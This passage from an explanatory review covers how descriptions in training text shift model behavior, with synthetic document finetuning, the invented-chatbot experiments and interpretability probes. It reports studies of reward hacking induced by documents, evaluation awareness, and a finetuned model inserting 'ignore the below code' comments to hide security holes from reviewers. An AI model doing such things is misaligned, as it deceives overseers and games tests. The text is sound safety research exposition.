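# How descriptions in training documents change what a language model does

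## Descriptions, demonstrations and what happens inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, and nearly everything it can do comes from its training text. Some of that text describes how people, companies or machines behave. Since 2023, several research groups have found that such descriptions can change the behavior of a model trained on them, even when no training example shows the behavior and nothing in the later conversation mentions it. For instance, a model trained on text saying that a certain chatbot answers in German may answer in German when it plays that chatbot. Researchers can now produce such effects deliberately, but they understand much less about what happens inside the network between the description and the behavior.

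Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, distinguish demonstrations, which perform a behavior, from descriptions, which only state it. In one of their experiments, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant refuses to give medical advice, and the descriptions were sentences telling the model to give advice about particular body parts. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, made the same distinction for reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Their documents discuss an assistant's tendency to do this but contain no instance of it. The distinction matters because an article that reprints a transcript of an assistant cheating contains a demonstration, and a model that cheats after training on it may only be continuing a familiar kind of transcript.

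### Why articles about a behavior should matter in a chat

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

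which is small when the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. Developers first do this on an enormous body of text (pretraining), and the result is a base model.

A base model can already hold a rough conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that when the model is given a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", its continuation of the Assistant's turn serves as the reply. Post-training then shapes those replies through examples, preferences or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The Assistant is thus a character whose lines the model predicts, much as it would predict those of a character in a novel.

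It is not obvious why training on an article would change a model's replies to users. Suppose an article says that reward models, which score answers during post-training, favor recipes with chocolate. Training on that sentence raises the probability of "chocolate" after the words that precede it, but does not directly train the model's reply to a user who asks for a soup recipe. The model could lower its loss just as much by learning a fact about reward models without changing its soup recipes. Similarly, base models learn a great deal about arson from newspapers, but the assistants built on them do not generally recommend it. Training on the article could still affect replies because the same weights produce both kinds of text, but we cannot predict from this alone which replies will change or in which direction.

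Researchers call information "out-of-context" when a model uses it even though it appeared only in the training data, not in the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, also applies the term to reasoning in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial steps, none of which appear in its context window.

### Recall, endorsement and action

A cook reads in a magazine that cakes bake best at 450°F, where ordinary recipes say 350°F. Repeating the figure a week later is recall, thinking it correct is endorsement, and setting the oven to 450 is action. A sceptical cook remembers the article but still bakes at 350. Another may set the oven to 450 because an employer insists, while thinking it absurd. A third forgets the article but keeps setting the oven to 450 out of habit.

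Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents making this claim about cakes. They asked the model about baking temperatures directly, and also asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The direct question mostly tests recall, while the oven code tests whether the model acts on the claim, since a model could store the sentence without using it when writing code.

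A model can act on a claim from its training documents even if it rejects the claim when asked to judge it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The model then used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but it picked the true account when shown both accounts side by side and asked to judge between them. In another case, the documents claimed that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When the researchers instructed the model to hide security holes in users' programs, it sometimes placed such comments in its code, although it almost never accepted the claim about reviewers in the side-by-side test.

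A model that is only recalling its training documents can also be mistaken for one that is acting on them. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an automated classifier flagged a good deal of reward-seeking reasoning in the smallest model. When the researchers looked at the transcripts, they found the model repeating facts from its training documents instead of reasoning about the request.

Endorsement is the hardest of the three to identify. Wang and colleagues loosely define belief in a fact as behaving consistently with it across a wide range of contexts, but leave open whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Under their definition, a model that uses the cubic law in one setting and rejects it in another has something like a partial belief. Distinguishing endorsement from action requires a separate measure of whether the model treats the statement as true, such as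 the side-by-side test or a reading of the network's internal state.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Real training data usually mixes descriptions and demonstrations of the same behavior, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers therefore create their own data. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

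Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds. Slocum and colleagues note that this background also settles side questions, such as whether the year is still the same length if gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers then extract key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model lists the kinds of document that might mention it, such as a news report or a textbook chapter, proposes specific ideas for each kind, and writes several documents for each idea. It then criticizes and revises every document. Wang and colleagues at first credited this revision with a large gain, but they later found that a bug had withheld the universe context from the model writing the first drafts. With the bug fixed, the gain was modest.

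In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a corpus about a fictional company whose models add a special symbol to their answers when they judge that someone is testing them. The team started from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for 33,000 ideas in total. With up to ten documents per idea, the final corpus held 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens, or roughly 550 tokens per document. Minor facts don't ordinarily get that much coverage, so SDF results show what concentrated description can do, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of a few stray articles on the web.

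The model then trains on the documents with the pretraining loss, as though they were more web text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and added 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without the web pages and the tag, the model brought up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

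Researchers can do this training at different points. Slocum and colleagues applied it to a finished chat model. Hu and colleagues applied it to base models and ran post-training afterwards, which is now often called midtraining. Midtraining is closer to how a description would reach a commercial model, and it lets researchers test whether the effect survives post-training.

They can also choose how much of the network to change. Full finetuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of them. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 (the width of $B$) trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA uses fewer computing resources, but it also limits the kinds of change that training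 can make, which affects how far researchers can generalize from what they find inside a LoRA-trained model.

Stating the claim in the prompt uses even fewer resources. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the trained models abandoned the facts more readily when challenged repeatedly than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

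### Reading and changing activations

As text passes through the network, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. One can treat each list as a point $h$ in a space of several thousand dimensions. Interpretability research studies what networks compute internally, and much of it looks for directions in that space that correspond to recognizable concepts. Such a direction, or a unit that responds to one concept, is called a feature.

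A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features in bulk. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i,$$

with the restriction that only a few of the strengths $f_i$ may differ from zero at once. Here $b$ is a fixed offset and each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers then look at the passages on which a feature responds most strongly and give it a label. The label is their interpretation, and a feature they name "flattery" may respond to something narrower or broader.

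With a probe, the researcher instead chooses the property first. To find a truth direction, Wang and colleagues took 200 pairs of correct and incorrect English–Spanish translations, recorded the activations in a middle layer, and subtracted the average for the incorrect translations from the average for the correct ones. The probe classifies an activation as "true" if it lies far along the resulting direction. Before applying the probe to the implanted claims, they tested it on simple statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, where its accuracy averaged 0.95.

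Both instruments yield correlations. A probe can show that information is present in the activations even if the network never uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued a large amount of information in activations, and they caution that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from its presence. Slocum and colleagues, for example, trained a truth probe that could tell many implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. Part of what the probe had picked up was how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may therefore have been detecting the style of the documents rather than hidden disbelief in the model.

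Causal evidence requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model writes, giving $h + \alpha v$, and check whether the behavior changes. In suppression, they remove the component of $h$ along $v$. Marks and colleagues describe features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond to text in which people display those traits. Adding one of these features to the activations makes the Assistant display the trait too. Similarly, *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that shifting activations along a truth direction changes which statements the model judges to be true.

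If adding a direction (steering) produces a behavior, the direction is sufficient for that behavior, though training may have produced it in a different way. If removing the direction (suppression) eliminates the behavior, the behavior depended on that direction, provided that removing a random direction of the same size does less damage. Comparing a model trained on the documents with an otherwise identical model trained without them is also a causal experiment, but it shows only that the documents changed the behavior, not how they did so.

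### Four candidate mechanisms

The literature contains four accounts of how descriptions in training documents change what a model does. All four can be true of the same model, and different descriptions may work in different ways, but the accounts imply different results.

**Retrieval at the time of answering.** The model may store the description much as it stores any fact, with some layer retrieving it when a relevant request arrives. Meinke and Evans call this the simplest possibility. Models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps. In an example from Evans, a model that must answer immediately names Camilo José Cela as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, presumably by finding the year and then the laureate in a single pass through the network. If retrieval explains the behavior, features for the description's content should become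 active before the behavior appears, and suppressing them should stop it. Prompting the model to recall the description should strengthen the effect. A model that cannot retrieve the description in any form should not act on it.

**Consequences worked out during training.** Meinke and Evans also suggest that the network derives conclusions during training and stores them, so that it only has to retrieve them when it answers. The model would then add chocolate to the soup recipe without using anything it had stored about reward models. Suppressing the features that represent the description should leave the behavior unchanged, and the behavior could outlast the model's ability to state its source. But if suppression fails to change the behavior, that only weakly supports this account, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong features.

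**A changed character.** In the view of Marks and colleagues, post-training gives the model evidence about who the Assistant is, and a document that describes the Assistant gives it the same sort of evidence. The model then predicts the lines of a somewhat different character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent the many characters they can play, found that the average difference in activations between the default Assistant and the other characters lies along the main direction in which characters differ from one another. Marks and colleagues add that the same axis exists in models before post-training. If this account is right, a statement about the Assistant should change the model's behavior much more than the same statement about a stranger. Traits that usually accompany the described one should shift with it, because a character is a bundle of traits. Inside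 the model, activations should shift along the directions that represent character traits, and steering against that shift should undo the change in behavior. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that on several tasks a LoRA adapter in effect pushes the model's activations in one nearly constant direction, toward a concept. On these tasks, training only a steering vector, which adds a fixed direction to the activations, gave the same generalization. They trained on examples, not descriptions, and on a task with a hidden trigger neither the adapter nor the vector generalized as hoped.

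*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). It compared activations on the opening tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts before and after finetuning. The average difference reflected the subject of the training data, and adding an amplified version of it to the activations made the models write text resembling that data. When the researchers removed the difference, the models did worse on their finetuning data and better on unrelated text. For a small model trained on the false baking advice, the words most closely tied to the difference included "culinary" and "masterful". The false temperature was not among them, so in that case the difference revealed the documents' topic but not the false claim.

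If training adds a constant vector to the model's activations, the behavior should appear in requests unrelated to the description as well as related ones, and subtracting that vector should weaken it in both. The stray mentions of implanted facts that Slocum and colleagues took steps to prevent fit this pattern. A rule that applies only under some condition is harder to explain with a constant vector, though the vector can still interact with the rest of the prompt. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the constant difference, which allows a fairly direct test. If a model trained on such a mixture still does what the documents describe, the constant vector is probably not the cause.

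## Fictional chatbots: reciting a description without following it

The German-answering chatbot in the opening example comes from *Taken out of context* (2023), by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues. They were concerned that a model might one day pass a safety test because it had read about the test, since papers and online discussions describing such tests end up in training data. To find out whether the models of the time could do anything similar, the team finetuned them on descriptions of invented chatbots, then asked them to answer as those chatbots with neither the description nor an example in the prompt.

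### Seven invented chatbots

Each of the seven chatbots had an animal's name and a single task. Pangolin, for instance, answers in German, and Aardvark replies to a country's name with that country's international calling code. The team trained six base models: four sizes of GPT-3, the largest with 175 billion weights, and two sizes of LLaMA-1, with 7 and 13 billion.

In the one-step test, the prompt contains the chatbot's name and a user's input, such as a question about the weather, and the model writes the chatbot's reply. For Pangolin, a German reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0. Berglund and colleagues used 100 inputs for each of the seven chatbots and averaged the scores. Before finetuning, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2%.

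They first trained this model on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, for up to five passes through the data. It never scored above 6%, and it did worse after five passes than after one. The team attributed even the small gain to errors in the automatic grading of one task.

They then added two kinds of text to the training data. The first was paraphrases of the descriptions. ChatGPT turned a few handwritten versions of each description into 300 different ones, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the team checked by hand that none was itself an example of the task. The second was 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots, along with descriptions of those chatbots. In one demonstration, a chatbot called Oryx "thinks" that it is Oryx and so must respond in French, and then does so. The demonstrations therefore showed how to act on a description, but only for chatbots that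 were not tested.

With paraphrases alone, the largest GPT-3 scored 17%. With demonstrations alone, it did no better than the untrained model, and with both it scored 37%. The 17% is the better estimate of the effect of descriptions by themselves, because the model also learned from the demonstrations that a chatbot's description predicts its replies.

The two-step test leaves out the chatbot's name. Extra training documents state that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, and the prompt asks for the reply of Latent's AI assistant. The model has to connect Latent to Pangolin and then recall that Pangolin replies in German, and no document about Latent mentions German. The larger LLaMA model had the highest average accuracy, at 9%.

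These averages combine tasks with very different results. The table gives the percentage of correct replies in the one-step test after training with both paraphrases and demonstrations.

| Chatbot | Described behavior | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA-1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Repeats one fixed sentence | 100 | 60 | 76 |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | 70 | 0 | 51 |
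| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Narwhal | Labels the sentiment of the input | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in the input | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the smallest GPT-3's average of 10% comes from Quokka's sentence, "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Pangolin, the study's running example, scored zero with all four sizes of GPT-3.

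### The gap between recall and action

A model might fail these tests because it has not retained the descriptions. To check this, Berglund and colleagues asked the models about the chatbots' tasks, using 50 prompts that were not in the training data, and searched the answers for keywords. Even the smallest models reached optimal recall once they had enough training data. The smallest GPT-3 could therefore state what the chatbots do, but it did those things only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the largest.

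Some of this gap arises because the models can't do the tasks. A small model may not know the calling code for Zimbabwe, and small models also did worse than larger ones when the researchers put the task description in the prompt. But models of every size scored lower when the description was only in their training data, so inability cannot explain the whole gap.

The recall test is limited too, because it shows only that a model can produce the description when a prompt asks for it. The model may not retrieve the description when a user asks Pangolin about the weather. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Across seven wordings of the one-step test, the largest GPT-3's average ranged from 5% to 42%. Under one wording of the two-step test, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, even though they had scored zero on German under another wording of the easier one-step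 test. GPT-3 could evidently learn the link between Pangolin and German, but whether it used that link depended on the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues' model likewise followed its described rule about a special symbol more reliably when the prompt told it which model it was.

An informal replication, *Some quick follow up experiments to Taken out of context*, found that in many of the successes the model restated the task before doing it. Once it has written "calling code", it can finish the reply using what it has learned about calling codes in general, much as if the user had asked for one. When the replication stopped counting such replies, the average score fell from 34% to 17%. Adding a few examples to the prompt brought the stricter score back to about the earlier level, which suggests that the model could often skip the restatement but needed examples of the format the test required.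 Berglund and colleagues had looked for recitation in ten replies per task and found none. The replication used a slightly newer GPT-3 and a stricter standard that counted even naming the task as recitation.

This matters for the retrieval account because when a model writes out the description and then follows it, the description affects its behavior through the text of the reply. That leaves little to explain inside the network. Only replies that don't restate the description require the model to go from name to behavior internally.

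### Why paraphrases might help

Berglund and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrasing but did not establish its cause. Replying to readers of *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, an online post about the study, they said they had not tested whether variety itself helps or whether the 300 sentences happen to include a few especially useful ones. One guess in that discussion was that repeating the best 20 or so would work better than using all 300.

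The informal replication offers some evidence that the kind of variety matters. In it, GPT-4 rewrote the descriptions as poems, reports and other unlikely forms. This raised the German score from 0% to 20% and helped the calling-code task most, but several other tasks did not improve, and adding more rewrites had no further effect.

One possible explanation is overfitting, in which a model learns the exact wording of its training data at the expense of anything more general. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text helps a model learn the facts in it for only about 20 exposures, after which performance levels off and then drops sharply. Paraphrases prevent the drop. Larger batches (the sets of documents that a model processes between updates to its weights) also prevent it, probably because each batch then includes more general text. With very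 large batches, paraphrases gave no consistent benefit. Berglund and colleagues' first attempt looks like overfitting, since they used 300 identical copies and batches of only eight documents, and further passes made the result worse. If overfitting is the explanation, 20 copies of one sentence mixed into large batches of ordinary text should work about as well as 300 paraphrases, but Berglund and colleagues did not try this.

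Another explanation is that varied text changes where the model stores the fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used linear probes to study how models encode facts about people. A model trained without varied rewordings could memorize its training text, but the facts about a person were not linearly encoded in the activations at that person's name. The model had great difficulty answering questions about those facts, even after further training to follow instructions. If the same is true of the chatbot models, one trained on identical copies would produce "German" only after the exact words that came before it in training. One trained on 300 different sentences might encode the fact in its activations at the word "Pangolin", and could then use it whatever else is in the prompt. This would explain why a model needs varied text both to recall the fact under new prompts and to act on it,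 but nobody has probed the chatbot models to check.

Word order seems a less likely cause. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" does not give his name when asked who the mayor was. They called this the Reversal Curse and suggested that training data should present facts in both orders, as some of the paraphrases do. But the one-step test gives the model the chatbot's name and requires the behavior, and a sentence such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German" already puts the name first.

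### Inferring the name from the behavior

Order does matter if a model has to infer the name Pangolin from German replies. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) with two OpenAI chat models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained.

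The later study reused Pangolin and Albatross from the earlier one, limited Albatross to wrong yes-or-no answers, and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data consisted of 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. Some questions went from behavior to name, such as which chatbot suits users who want German, so the model had been trained on the facts in the direction the test required.

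At test time, the prompt contained a few earlier exchanges in which the replies, presented as the model's own, fitted one of the chatbots. The researchers then asked the model what its name was and how it behaved. They used 100 different conversation histories for each number of exchanges.

After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time. A version of GPT-4o without the description training did not show this ability. However, the trained model already called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it had seen any sample replies, so the samples explain only the rise from 49% to 84%. The description training alone produced the initial 49%, which is surprising because the training answers referred to Pangolin in the third person. Those answers appeared as the replies of a "helpful, harmless,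 and honest assistant", which may have blurred the difference between knowing about Pangolin and being Pangolin.

GPT-4o did not infer the other two names, and it called itself Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowels. Imran and colleagues considered whether "Pangolin" was easier to produce because it can take fewer tokens, but noted that this would not explain why the model also described Pangolin's behavior more readily than the other chatbots' behavior. GPT-4o mini inferred none of the names, so the positive result holds for only one of the three chatbots, and in only one of the two models.

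*Cross-context abduction*, an earlier account of the same experiments, also repeated the one-step test with these models, telling them in the prompt which chatbot they were. GPT-4o gave many more false answers than its control, GPT-4o mini showed an effect for German, and neither model used significantly more words beginning with vowels. There was no clear trend with size, whereas larger models had followed descriptions better in the 2023 study.

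### Later training toward the described behavior

A description that rarely changes behavior by itself can still make the behavior much easier to train. Berglund and colleagues showed this with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. They trained one version on descriptions of ten chatbots and a control version on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. Both then underwent reinforcement learning on a prompt, written in English, that named Pangolin and asked for a film review. The reward for a reply $y$ was

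$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{is\_german}(y),$$

where the first term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and the second is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise.

The control version learned to write enthusiastic reviews in English, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. It never learned to answer in German, which gave ten times the reward. After 500 training steps, the version trained on documents about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time, with a reward of 9.16. These are averages over 50 runs.

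Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. In the one-step test, a LLaMA of this size had answered in German 9% of the time, and even a much lower rate would give the training some German replies to reward. The control version almost never produced German, so there was nothing to strengthen. In this experiment, the difference between a few percent and almost zero probably decided the outcome of training, though a behavioral test might dismiss a rate of a few percent as a failure to follow the description.

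The model mostly learned a narrow habit from the reward. Berglund and colleagues checked two other chatbots that the documents described as speaking French and Spanish. Both used slightly more German than before, at less than about a tenth of Pangolin's rate. The one described as speaking Spanish increased its use of Spanish from 0.01% to 0.15%, which is at most a weak sign that the model had also learned to follow descriptions in general.

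Imran and colleagues ran a related experiment with Axolotl, using ordinary finetuning instead of reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-4o in seven successive rounds on replies with increasing shares of words starting with a vowel, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. The model trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while the control took all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. This comparison is weaker than the one with Pangolin because the control had no description training, so the gap could partly reflect finetuning on 900 short answers, regardless of their content. A control trained only on the Pangolin and Albatross descriptions would have addressed this.

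The researchers also asked the model for its name after each round, to see whether it had worked out which chatbot it was becoming. It called itself Axolotl more often up to the second round, then less often, and from the sixth round it did so less than before the rounds began. Its use of vowels rose sharply only from the fourth round. Imran and colleagues raise the possibility that the model may have identified itself early and then forgotten the name as training continued. But one would also expect to see the model behave more like Axolotl while using the name less if the behavior did not depend on the name.

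### What the tests leave open about the inside of the model

Neither study examined activations, so both can only suggest what happens between the description and the reply. Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms for the inference of a name. In the first, the model silently infers a description from the replies it sees (this speaker answers in German) and then looks up which chatbot fits it. In the second, training has simply moved the chatbot's name $c$ close to its description $d_c$ in the model's internal space, so that

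$$\|\phi(c) - \phi(d_c)\| < \epsilon,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the internal representation and $\epsilon$ is a small distance. German text then activates the idea of German, which activates "Pangolin" because it is nearby.

*Cross-context abduction* extends the second mechanism to the 2023 results. If training draws "Pangolin" toward "German", and "German" is already close to German words, then a prompt containing "Pangolin" makes German words more likely without the model representing the statement that Pangolin answers in German. A reader of the 2023 study raised a similar objection about the smallest models, which did well mainly on Quokka's fixed sentence. Berglund and colleagues replied that in a replication with other tasks, the second-smallest GPT-3 model still did better than the smallest, and they took this as a sign that more than the simplest association was involved.

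Looking up descriptions and merely associating words that appear together predict different behavior. Imran and colleagues note that a model that looks up descriptions could also say which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, or whether the chatbot that wrote them is named after an amphibian, while a model relying on association alone could not. Another test would be to train a model on documents stating that Pangolin never answers in German. Association would still push the model toward German, but a model that used the statement's meaning would avoid it. Neither study ran such tests.

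The chatbot results count against the simplest form of the constant-vector account, because one fixed addition to the activations could not easily make the same model give calling codes as Aardvark and antonyms as Raccoon. Accuracy also fell only modestly when Berglund and colleagues mixed in ordinary web text, up to 80% of the training data, although such mixing removes most of the constant difference in other finetuned models.

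The model could still be relying on a vector tied to the chatbot's name. Wang and colleagues studied steering vectors in Google's Gemma 3 12B. In two of their tasks, a model learns about something hidden behind a code name, such as a real city that the training data calls "City 12345". Adding a vector only at the code name was enough for the model to answer new questions about the city. This resembles the suggestion that paraphrasing places the fact at the word "Pangolin". But these tasks also used examples, such as distances between cities, so the result may not apply to descriptions of a chatbot's behavior.

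Accuracy on the two-step test also cannot show when the model connects Latent with German, a question Evans raises in a tutorial. The model would give the same reply whether it combined the two facts during training or retrieved them while answering.

The tests also do not show whether a model endorses the description. Nothing in its earlier training contradicts a claim about an invented chatbot, so it can follow the description without choosing between the description and something else it has learned. Berglund and colleagues did run one experiment in which a more reliable and a less reliable news source gave conflicting descriptions, but they tested only which description the model would repeat.

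## Statements that contradict the examples, and statements marked reliable

Descriptions in real training data can conflict with examples, unlike the descriptions of Pangolin. A model might train on articles predicting that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028, and also on conversations, all from 2023 or earlier, in which the assistant is harmless. Meinke and Evans had this scenario in mind when they ran three small experiments in 2023 in which descriptions contradicted examples. Their results raise the question of whether a model connects a statement with a behavior while training on the statement or later, when it answers.

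### Teachers by country

The main experiment used 300 short profiles of teachers, each beginning with the teacher's sex. In one version, 80% of the European teachers were men and 80% of the African teachers were women. The training data also contained sentences about six countries with no profiles, such as a statement that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. So for Italy, the profiles from the rest of Europe suggest that 20% of teachers are women, while the sentences suggest about 90%.

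Meinke and Evans compared models trained with and without the sentences. They measured the change in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{with}}}{1-p_{\text{with}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{without}}}{1-p_{\text{without}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the sex that the sentences favor. Going from 20% to 90% takes a shift of about 3.6. In the table, the last column applies each model's average shift to a starting point of exactly 20%.

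| Model | Weights | Average shift | 20% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% |
| Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% |

All the models moved toward the descriptions, but none came close to following them. Model size had little effect. The largest GPT-3 has over 400 times as many weights as the smallest, but its shift was less than twice as large, and both Llama models shifted more than either. Larger models had a clearer advantage in the chatbot tests, perhaps because those tests required a complete response, such as a correct calling code. Here a model only had to make one word more likely, which even a small model can do.

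The other two experiments gave similar results. In the medical-advice experiment, the sentences about body parts shifted a Llama-2 chat model's log-odds of giving advice by 0.58, which raises a 1% chance to slightly less than 2% (Meinke and Evans give 3%, which would require a shift of 1.1). In the weather experiment, statements about sunny or rainy months shifted GPT-3's weather reports by 0.34. However, when the weather alternated between even and odd years, statements about particular years had no measurable effect.

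A model could produce such shifts just by associating "Italy" with "female". To guard against this, Meinke and Evans wrote about half of the sentences as denials, such as "There are scarcely any male teachers present in [country]", so that both words appeared about equally often. They also replaced "male" and "female" with "men" and "women", which left a shift of 0.35 in the largest GPT-3 but only 0.02 in the smallest. Sentences that named only a country's large cities still changed the profiles of teachers from that country, by 0.22 in the largest model. The larger models, at least, were responding partly to the meaning of the sentences.

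The shifts in the table fit both explanations that Meinke and Evans proposed: recall of the sentence at a middle layer, and a conclusion drawn during finetuning. Even the city results fit both. A model could connect Milan to Italy while answering, but training on sentences about Milan could also directly change its predictions for Italy if the two names have similar internal representations.

In another condition, the researchers added accurate descriptions of countries that did have profiles. This gave the model evidence that such sentences predict the profiles, but the shift in the largest GPT-3 model rose only from 0.52 to 0.64. A model that weighed statements by how accurate similar ones had been might have shifted more.

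### Tags with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) made two sources differ much more sharply in reliability. They replaced the names of famous people with aliases, which were random strings, and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on questions and answers about these people. They also wrote one-line definitions in which each alias was said to stand for a particular person, for example "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings.

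In the first stage of training, definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did. For example, the answers about "xyz" showed that xyz was a queen, as its reliable definition implied. If an unreliable definition identified "abc" as Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some tagged reliable and others unreliable, and no questions. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every new definition were true.

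The model answered better when the new definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly which name an alias stood for. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned in the first stage which tag marked reliable definitions. Its training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so it had apparently learned the text of the unreliable definitions just as well but made less use of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

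When the tags did not predict accuracy in the first stage, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When they predicted it 95% of the time, the model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers showed which definitions were true. The effect first became noticeable in models with about one billion weights and grew with model size. It also appeared in a small image-recognition network, so it does not depend on understanding language.

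On the direct question about names, definitions with a third tag, new in the second stage, did better than those with the reliable tag. This fits poorly with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain it. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag did better than the third tag. The reliable tag did better than the unreliable tag in both versions, but in the two-stage version the model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable one.

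### Selecting while answering

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two mechanisms, which could both be operating. In selective retrieval, the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places in its weights. During the first stage, it learns to retrieve the reliable ones when answering. New definitions are then stored near old ones with the same tag, so the model retrieves them only if the old ones were reliable.

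If the model checks the tag while answering, its activations should contain information about the tag. The researchers trained linear probes on activations from questions about an alias, to predict which tag its definition had carried. The probes failed when definitions followed the standard order of tag, alias, name, but succeeded when the alias came before the tag, presumably because a model trained on that order has to predict the tag from the alias. The advantage for reliable definitions appeared with both orders, so it does not seem to depend on the tag being readable from the activations when the model answers.

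This is only moderate evidence, because the same probes also failed to detect whether an alias had a definition, even though definitions changed the model's answers. The model could also have learned to retrieve definitions only from the place where it stores reliable ones, without identifying the tag.

Probes can recover other facts about when and how a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with one billion weights on six sets of aliases, one after another. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases the probe had not been trained on. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's activations can therefore contain information about when it learned about an alias, which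 makes the failure to find the tag a little more informative.

### When one training step helps another

The second mechanism, gradient alignment, operates during training. A gradient lists how much the loss would rise for a small increase in each weight, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If $g_d$ is the gradient for a definition, $g_q$ the gradient for a related question, and $\eta$ the step size, then a step on the definition changes the loss on the question by about

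$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, g_d \cdot g_q.$$

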